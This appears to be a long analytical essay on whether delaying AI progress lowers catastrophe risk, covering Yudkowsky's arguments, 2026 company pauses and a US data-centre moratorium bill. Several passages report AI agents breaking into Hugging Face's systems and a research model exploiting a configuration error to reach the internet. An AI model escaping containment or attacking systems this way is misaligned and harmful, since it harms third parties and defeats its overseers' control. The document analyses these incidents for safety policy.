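Yudkowsky himself argued for a low slip in June 2013, although he didn't use the term. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he considered a race between friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people, and unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI would need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, so the work would have to happen largely in sequence. Unfriendly AI could more easily come from many people cobbling pieces together, and would gain more from computing power. He concluded that slower growth would set back unfriendly AI more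 than friendly AI, and he wished for worlds in which the deadline was 2055 instead of 2035.

Yudkowsky's argument can be put in terms of the parallelization exponent λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 for AI research in general but only 0.2 for safety research, and a cut removes 5% of both. In a near miss, the two kinds of work would finish at almost the same time, so assume both have four years left. With constant effort, superintelligence arrives 38 days late and readiness comes 15 days late, which is about 40% as long a delay and matches the ratio of the two exponents. If both kinds of effort were growing fivefold a year, the delays would be about 11 days and 8 days, and the second would be 75% as long as the first. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore helps less after a one-off cut in a fast-growing field, because both kinds of research soon regain their former size.

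One commenter on the 2013 essay described a slip of 100%, writing that a slower economy "merely delays" whichever outcome was coming if it leaves the proportions of different kinds of work unchanged. That would be true if safety research and AI research slowed equally. Cutting only the development of more powerful AI would do better, because safety researchers could keep working.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work* reverses Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. If an economy gets richer without adding many more people, each person can get more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, gains hours for thinking, so one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done in parallel. On this view, growth helps the sequential work that Yudkowsky wanted to protect. A cut in AI research could deprive safety researchers of AI tools that would have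 made each of them faster, and the more they rely on such tools, the more the cut would delay their work.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument relied on so many separate claims that their combined probability was below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if one splits it into enough steps and leaves out the other routes to the same result, giving a moon landing as an example. His reply makes the 1% figure less convincing, but it doesn't show that safety research is harder to do in parallel.

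### Whether safety research needs years or better models

Nate Soares made the argument about sequence more precise in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He imagines that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years is then "a death sentence", even if all the parallel work is completed in exchange.

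In the same example, if such an AI were instead 24 years away, a two-year delay would save everyone and a six-month delay would save no one. Soares offers this as a simplification, but he does expect the scarce resource to be serial time, meaning years of work that must happen one after another. He cites general relativity, which seems to have required one person, Einstein, to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Some fields advance only when a new generation has learned the old framework well enough to see what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three such generations, five years won't be enough, however many brilliant people join at the end.

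In a dialogue Soares invented, an AI developer argues that alignment is hard partly because there is no advanced artificial mind to study. If the developer built more powerful AI now and stopped at the brink, researchers would have something to examine, and the danger would attract talent and money. On this view, delaying the models would also delay the research that depends on them, so the readiness slip would be high. Soares answers that nobody is likely to have much time at the brink, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, companies publish their secrets or fail to protect them, and excited people persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

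Some readers doubted that alignment needs a grand theory. One suggested that researchers could develop practical methods that work on current AI systems, then use those systems to help align slightly more capable ones, and so on. This could succeed if the methods always stay ahead of the next system. Another pointed out that some questions only make sense above a certain level of capability. For example, researchers can mostly interpret the filters inside a large image-recognition network, but not those inside a small one trained on handwritten digits. A third noted that engineering fields often advance much faster in wartime, when many people work in parallel. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet that kind of engineering problem, because researchers don't know what a solution would involve even in principle.

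Both sides are probably right about some of the work. Developing new concepts takes years and doesn't require the latest model, so a delay helps it. Testing whether a particular system deceives its users requires having that system, so delaying the system delays the testing by the same amount. How much a delay is worth depends on which kind of work finishes last. If the conceptual work finishes last, a delay postpones the end of safety research very little, even if nine tenths of that research has to wait for better models.

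Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors describe as rough, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds AI takeover less likely in the later worlds because more people would be working on the problem, science and philosophy would have advanced, and progress after automation would probably be slower, giving developers more time to use trusted weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones. According to the note, the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If safety research grew at that pace throughout a delay, 12 extra days would increase it by only 0.3–0.7%, while an extra year would increase it by 10–25%.

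However, part of Forethought's comparison does not apply to a deliberate delay. One reason to expect slower progress in the later worlds is that AI may turn out to be hard to improve, which would explain both the late date and the slow progress afterwards. A law that postpones superintelligence doesn't make AI harder to improve. The extra years of safety research are a more relevant benefit, because people could also do that research during a deliberate delay.

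Forethought also mentions a way waiting could make things worse. Current AI systems learn from human writing before their later training, which may make it fairly easy to teach them human values. A later kind of AI might skip human writing and learn only to win, as a system trained purely on strategy games would. A twelve-day delay would hardly give developers time to switch to that kind, but a long delay might. Much of the existing safety research might then no longer apply, and the date by which developers are ready could move back by more than the length of the delay.

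*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes the further risk of using up the opportunity to delay too early. If developers can slow down only by a limited amount, perhaps because they have a small lead over their rivals, and if safety research becomes more productive when advanced systems exist, they might do better to save the slowing for later. An early delay could then have a slip above 100%, because it would use up the time for a more useful delay near the end. Grace thinks such arguments could go either way. They apply mainly to delays that reduce how much developers can slow down later, and not to a cut that leaves everyone free to slow down again.

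### Whether politics follows the calendar or the news

If readiness comes through a worldwide ban instead of safe technology, the slip depends on what makes governments act.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argued that states restrict a dangerous technology only after it has frightened them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol once they had clear evidence of damage to the ozone layer. News coverage of the 1988 gas attack on Halabja in Iraq helped bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commenter concluded that advocates should have draft legislation ready for when AI causes a comparable shock.

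If that is how politics works, delaying powerful AI also delays the shock and the ban that follows it. A one-off 5% cut in a growing field would make every later milestone about 12 days late, including the first AI disaster that scares governments, so governments would have no more time between that disaster and superintelligence than before. Slower growth, by contrast, would lengthen that interval. If superintelligence would have followed the first disaster by a year, making AI progress 5% slower would give governments about 19 more days to respond.

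Other parts of politics follow the calendar regardless of AI progress. Elections take place on fixed dates, diplomats need months to negotiate a text, and even after a shock, someone still has to write the inspection rules. The commenter who hoped that a pause at Google's laboratory could allow time for global legislation was counting on this kind of work.

Grace makes the most general case that such time is valuable. Suppose a huge effort delays superintelligence by only a couple of years. Each year contains eight billion person-years of human activity, so even if only a tiny fraction of it were useful, that would be a lot of work on the problem. Relations between governments change often, so an agreement that was impossible one year may become possible the next. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when people realized that a pandemic was coming. A year of delay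 could therefore create a chance of further delay, which would make h × d an underestimate because it counts only the original delay.

Grace also suggests, while admitting she may be unfair, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any finite delay as no delay, and so consider a regulation worthless if it cannot stop every dangerous project. That seems a fair criticism of the literal 5% claim, but a weaker one of Yudkowsky's wider view, which gives reasons for thinking the gap is large. In a 2022 passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that restraint by all the powerful developers "just delays this time limit". There he treated the deadline and the need to succeed on the first critical try as separate problems, and thought either alone would be a grave threat to humanity. On that view, the task would still be very dangerous even with unlimited time.

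Grace's list shows that many things could change in a year, but not how often any of them would avert a catastrophe. Some could make matters worse, since elections can remove a friendly government as easily as a hostile one. Random change helps on balance if disaster is otherwise nearly certain, because the odds can then improve much more than they can worsen. Pessimists therefore have more reason than optimists to value a delay of a few years.

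### Yudkowsky in 2013 and in 2026

In 2013 Yudkowsky counted slower progress as good news, and in 2026 he wrote that a cut in AI research would only mean dying slightly later. Someone could reasonably hold both views, because the delays differ so much in length. In 2013 he wished for worlds with an extra twenty years, while a 5% cut today might add 12 days. If h stayed at 2 points throughout, twenty years would lower the probability of catastrophe by 40 points, and 12 days by less than a tenth of a point.

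He also seems to have become more pessimistic. His 2013 essay treated the race as winnable if researchers had enough time, and he half-joked about looking for investments that would pay off in a long stagnation, because most surviving worlds would be stagnant. By 2022 he was writing about how to die with dignity. If he now thinks readiness is much further behind arrival than he did in 2013, he should also think h is lower and value a short delay less.

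The conflict partly remains despite the difference in length. If twenty extra years can save the world, the world must become ready at some point during those years, and nobody knows in advance when. A 12-day delay therefore has some chance of making the difference, unless something rules out near misses. The phrase "100% dead" excludes that chance.

In 2013, Yudkowsky did take such small chances seriously. He had several ideas for improving a country's economic growth and had considered publishing them as a list of nice things the world couldn't have. He thought there was only a tiny chance that anyone would adopt an idea because he had written about it, but he still felt inhibited about trying something that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded, "even if the probability of success is tiny". Kagan's customer reasons the same way, leaving the chicken on the shelf because of the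 small chance that buying it would trigger another order.

He also said he wasn't proposing to slow the world economy on purpose, since trying would probably have very little effect and many of the methods would be risky. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid the opportunities that came up. By the same standard, a lawful 5% cut to AI research in 2026 would be a small gain, provided the readiness slip was below 100% and the cut didn't use up support that a treaty would need. Yudkowsky could still say that campaigners should spend their effort on the treaty, because a worldwide law might close the whole gap and 12 days almost certainly would not. That argument is about priorities, and it holds even if a 5% cut saves 5.4 million lives in expectation.

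## When one company stops

The calculations so far assumed that nobody took up the work lost in the 5% cut. In practice, a company's rivals want its staff, customers and chips, and Yudkowsky expects them to carry on its work if it stops. Events in 2023 and 2026 fit his view that the delay would be short, probably a few months at most. But which company stops can matter more than the delay, and he says little about that.

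### Would the work move elsewhere?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky predicted that Google would replace Hassabis if he tried to close DeepMind, and that its researchers would go elsewhere if the founders ended its AI research.

Something similar nearly happened at OpenAI in November 2023. On the 17th, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a new AI laboratory to run, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. They claimed in a letter that directors had told executives the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Five days after the firing, Altman had a deal to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board.

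The threat supports Yudkowsky's prediction about Google's researchers. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres and had a licence to the technology, so the staff could probably have resumed work there fairly quickly. But nobody moved, so we don't know how many months a mass move would have delayed their work.

The prediction about Hassabis is less well supported. OpenAI's board had the legal power to replace its chief executive but could not do it because the staff wanted him back. If Hassabis had persuaded his researchers that DeepMind should close, Google might find him just as hard to replace. But OpenAI's employees had financial reasons to want the company to survive, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Google's researchers would be giving up a great deal of money by supporting the closure.

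Yudkowsky thinks individual researchers are replaceable too, but AI companies pay as if the best ones were not. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The bonuses are evidence that employers find these people hard to replace, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the whole field. A company can profit from hiring a rival's researcher even if AI as a whole advances no faster, because a short lead over competitors may be worth billions.

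A better argument against him is Soares's example of Einstein, who seems to have been necessary for general relativity. If progress towards superintelligence sometimes depends on one person, losing that person could delay it by years. That may be true of some future breakthrough, but recent progress doesn't seem to have depended on any one person, since several companies have reached nearly the same level within weeks of one another.

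AI may also be making ordinary research staff easier to replace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher OpenAI asked said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep these agents for three months. OpenAI says people are still central to the research, and the agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

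Yudkowsky's point about rivals buying the spare chips applies only if a company closes, sells its chips or stops ordering more. A company that pauses research keeps its chips and staff, so its rivals get neither, but it can use both for any research it has not paused.

### The lead sets the limit

Suppose the leading company would build superintelligence in 48 months and its closest rival in 51. If the leader pauses for six weeks, superintelligence arrives six weeks later. If the leader closes for good, the rival builds it three months later than the leader would have. The delay is therefore the leader's pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. If the rival closes instead, superintelligence still arrives in 48 months.

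Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If he is right, any one of them could cause a delay of about a few months at most.

This simple race leaves out what companies learn from one another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the American models would be less capable. Similarly, if the leader closed, its American rivals would have less to imitate, so the delay could be longer than its lead. But rivals that hired its researchers and bought its chips would catch up sooner.

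Treating all AI research as one shared effort gives a similar answer. If a company doing a quarter of the world's research stopped and the rest kept tripling every year, the delay would be about three months, using the same growth formula as for the 5% cut. If rivals made up half of the lost research, the delay would be about six weeks. Both figures are close to the "few months" that Yudkowsky allows for the loss of a researcher.

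### What the companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

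Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that most of the company kept working, with smaller training runs, other research and customer products all continuing. The larger runs were for future versions of OpenAI's Astra model, so pausing them did not directly delay the first version. OpenAI had slowed that version's release because it might be dangerously good at hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, six days after the large run restarted.

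The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If all of its research took 20% more resources, and its research effort tripled each year, the delay would be about two months. The true delay is probably much shorter, because only monitored work needs the extra computing, but that need continues after a pause ends.

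Anthropic, whose own incidents had been less severe, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It did not stop all training.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its internal use of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted.

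OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *AI #188*, the blogger thezvi attributes this to alignment failures. OpenAI instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model it described as approaching Astra's quality. By late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a successor to Astra, so customers waited less than two months longer for a better version. We can't tell whether OpenAI's research slowed, because a company can learn from a model, or even use it internally, without selling it.

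OpenAI's rivals carried on during its second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. Both models must have been nearly finished when the pause began, so their timing isn't evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage of it.

The longest announced delay came later, on 30 November, when Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Anthropic is also holding back general releases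 of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. At OpenAI, the working time that researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. If this extra work is useful, preparations for superintelligence could speed up while its arrival is delayed, which is better than preparations continuing at the same pace. However, hours worked are a poor measure of progress in alignment, and the attack may have caused the increase at OpenAI regardless of any pause.

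The Anthropic delay is also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the delay may not deserve much credit, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. But it acknowledges that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October stock-market filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences.

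### Did the frontier slow down?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were just behind with 166. If OpenAI had withdrawn Astra that month, the best available score would not have changed.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after OpenAI had paused training twice. It scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. Epoch had given Astra 167 in September and put the recent trend at about 14 points a year, so the frontier gained roughly half a year's worth of points in a little over two months.

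Those pauses could not have shown up in the index anyway. The index rises 14 points a year, so stopping the entire frontier for two weeks would hold it back by about half a point, and stopping it for six weeks would hold it back by 1.6 points. OpenAI's pauses stopped only part of one company, so any effect would be smaller than the differences between one model and the next. Anthropic's delay can't affect a released model until 2027.

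We also can't observe a 2026 in which the companies did not pause. The frontier might have advanced even faster, since AI itself seems to be speeding up the research. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that speed, a company could stop for six weeks and still make 92 weeks' worth of its former progress in a year. METR also warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). This will make the effect of a short pause even harder to see.

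The record of 2026 is good evidence that AI's frontier keeps advancing when one company briefly stops part of its work. No leading company closed for good that year, so the record is weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

### Why it matters who stops

Imagine three companies with equal chances of building superintelligence first. If the most careful one builds it, the probability that everyone dies is 60%. For the other two it is 80% and 90%. The overall probability is the average, about 77%.

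If the most careful company closes and the other two remain equally likely to win, the probability rises to 85%, which adds about 680 million expected deaths. The closure would also delay superintelligence. But if each year of delay lowers the probability by 2 percentage points, the more generous of the two rates used for the 5% cut, offsetting the increase would take more than four years, and a single company's lead is only a few months. If the least careful company closes instead, the probability falls to 70%, even without a delay.

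The numbers are invented, but a partial reduction can clearly do harm or good by changing which companies remain, as well as by causing delay. Which companies remain matters less to someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If all three companies would certainly kill everyone, the average risk is 100% whichever one leaves, so the careful company doesn't lower the chance of survival by closing. The case for a careful company staying in the race depends on its care making a real difference to whether people survive, not just to how well its current products behave.

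The same reasoning applies to individual researchers. When those who worry about extinction resign, their employer slows down somewhat, but the people who remain are less worried on average. Whether resigning helps depends on how much influence those researchers had and what they were working on.

A leader that pauses also uses up some of its lead. In the race above, a three-month lead gives it up to three months to check a dangerous system before the rival overtakes it. If it has already used six weeks on an earlier model, it has half as much time left. Anthropic may have lost part of its lead this way when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A leader may do better to save its lead for later, as Grace argued about limited opportunities to slow down.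 But a rival can erase a lead with one good model, and a company that always waits for a more important moment may never pause.

Amodei sees another reason for a careful company to stay near the front, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

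thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and even its best practices are inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent. In terms of the three companies, the closure of the careful one might then slow the other two by more than its lead, since they would have less competition to keep up with. They might also become less careful without its example. Nobody has measured either effect, so the 85% in the example could be too high or too low.

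### From a promise to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. It reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

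This is Yudkowsky's replacement argument plus the claim that a careful company's exit lowers the average level of care among the companies that remain. It is a reasonable argument against closing for good or pausing long enough to drop out of the race. It is weaker against a pause shorter than the company's lead, because the company would still be ahead when it resumed. The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to continue, since every competitor can think of itself as the careful one.

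By June, Anthropic was proposing a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its conditions were that the leading laboratories take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

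Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more urgent case in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from such weak models. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026. He expected the risk to fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities and developers used that time to advance alignment.

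How much that fall matters depends on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 2 percentage points a year, two years would halve a risk of 8% but only lower a risk of 80% to 76%. The company pauses of 2026 are also much too short to provide two years. If OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay had each stopped all frontier AI work, one after another, they would have gained 67 days.

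Amodei therefore proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, is about how developers could all pause when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous model. A joint pause would keep that company from falling behind because it reported the danger. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

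Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. In mid-September he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies reliably hold back dangerous models on their own, setting a common pace for the industry adds little. They have a commercial reason to do so when they notice a defect that would embarrass them or harm their customers, but much less reason when a rival is about to overtake them and the danger falls on everyone, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

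Others were more willing to follow. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, counts Hassabis among the supporters too, although endorsing a slower pace is a much smaller step than trying to close DeepMind. This is some evidence that one company's example can lead others to follow. But a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping a training run, and thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised.

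In November Anthropic went further and delayed its own training, although Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be safe. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. If so, his objection is mainly that other developers would replace any that stopped. Otherwise, he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the danger itself, which no treaty could settle.

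OpenAI's leaders responded to the November essay within hours, but their statement proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, not a delay to their next model. Anthropic has begun a smaller experiment. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier laboratory. Such a law would stop American companies from overtaking one another by skipping the wait, but it would not bind laboratories in other countries.

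## When one country restricts chips or data centres

How much a national law delays superintelligence depends on how much of the restricted work moves abroad and on whether the country leads or trails others in AI.

Some American politicians want to halt the construction of data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. That would slow the United States, which leads in AI. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, instead slow the country that is behind.

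### The American moratorium bill

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes a proposed data-centre ban to which supporters added a chip-export rule after he objected. He doesn't name it, but it is almost certainly the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which combines the same two measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on 25 March 2026, less than three weeks before the essay appeared.

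The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including those already under construction. Its definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Existing data centres could keep running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If companies could still swap old chips for new ones, they would keep gaining computing power without new buildings.

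The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Under those laws, federal reviewers would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities could veto them. Most of these conditions have nothing to do with superintelligence. The product review does, because reviewers would have to consider "the future of humanity", but it would come too late if a misaligned system escaped before its developer tried to release it.

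The export provision would require the secretary of commerce to ban sales of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few countries are likely to have such laws, so at first the ban would probably cover American allies as well as China. The ban might still miss many chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. Existing American rules already reach some chips made abroad with American technology, but the bill does not expressly extend its own ban to them.

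When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It had 20 by November, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece that attacks the bill. Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections. Two weeks later, several current and incoming House members held a press conference to demand the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

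That is a small part of the Democratic majority, and President Trump's administration wants more data centres. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). The bill is therefore unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he or enough Republicans change their minds.

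Heffernan also describes a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause the training and modification of every AI system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. Unlike the data-centre bill, which would let companies train whatever they liked on the chips they already had, it would restrict the dangerous work itself. By November neither chamber had held a hearing on the Act.

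### Where the blocked chips would go

Leakage happens when a restricted activity moves to a place where the restriction does not apply. Economists worry about it in climate policy because a carbon tax in one country can push steel production into another. For AI, the amount of leakage depends on what is in short supply.

If chips are scarce but buildings with power are plentiful, blocking a data centre in Ohio sends its chips elsewhere, perhaps to Norway, and the world has as much computing power as before. The same American company might even use those chips by renting the Norwegian data centre over the internet. But if electricity, permits and finished buildings are scarce, the chips sit unused until somebody builds another site, so the world has less computing power in the meantime.

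Yudkowsky treats chips as the scarce input and adds that "Earth has a lot of land" for data centres. That's true, but an AI company also needs a building, a very large supply of electricity and permission to connect the two.

The size of the country also matters. *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026), an opinion piece against the moratorium, puts the American share of newly acquired AI computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026. It gives no source, but the figure is good enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would have grown 3.3-fold in a year, and a moratorium keeps all new chips out of the United States for that year.

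If none of the blocked chips go elsewhere, the world's stock of chips grows by only about 50% and ends the year roughly eight months behind schedule. If half go elsewhere, it ends the year about three months behind. If all of them do, there is no delay. Eight months is an upper limit on the delay to superintelligence, because researchers would still be improving their algorithms. If manufacturers stored the blocked chips and sold them when the moratorium ended, the world could make up much of the lost time within months. This would be an overhang, where chips or methods that pile up during a slowdown allow a sudden jump afterwards.

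The bill's export ban is therefore important, because a moratorium without it would push chips towards other countries. If the ban covered chips made in Taiwan, most of the blocked chips would have no lawful destination.

### Whether chips or sites are scarce in late 2026

Chipmakers still can't meet demand. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that demand continued to exceed supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. The chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD also said demand was outpacing supply. Nvidia was trying to obtain more silicon wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Its data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion for the quarter.

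Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's growth, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of one kind of advanced packaging in 2025. No one could have doubled the output of AI chips that year by taking these components from other products. Epoch AI also found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, so the scarce component can change from year to year.

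There is also evidence that sites are in short supply. Kress called land, power and buildings critical to the expansion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment and leases between July and September, almost $5 billion less than it had forecast. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported that the shortfall arose because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Altman warned in November that companies can't open data centres at an ever faster rate, and that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders.

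Money may also be short. Kress said many AI laboratories and specialist cloud companies were growing faster than their finances could support. If a company can't borrow enough to fill one data centre, a law against building another won't slow it much.

This suggests that chips are scarce worldwide, while power and finished buildings are scarce in particular places. Nvidia could hardly keep doubling its sales if its customers had nowhere to put the chips. A limit in one town or state would therefore mostly move chips elsewhere. If the limit covered the entire United States, the rest of the world would have to house more than three times as many new chips as it now receives, and it could not quickly find the room. Lacalle says that a 100-megawatt data centre takes under a year to build in China, about two years in the United States and three and a half in Germany. If those figures are right,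 leakage would start small and grow over several years, and much of the available room would be in China, the country American lawmakers least want to supply.

### What happened in Texas

Texas is a small test case. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's main electricity grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. It also postponed a study that would determine how much electricity each project would get.

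When Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new data centres, he was worried about power bills, water and the reliability of the grid, not about superintelligence. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

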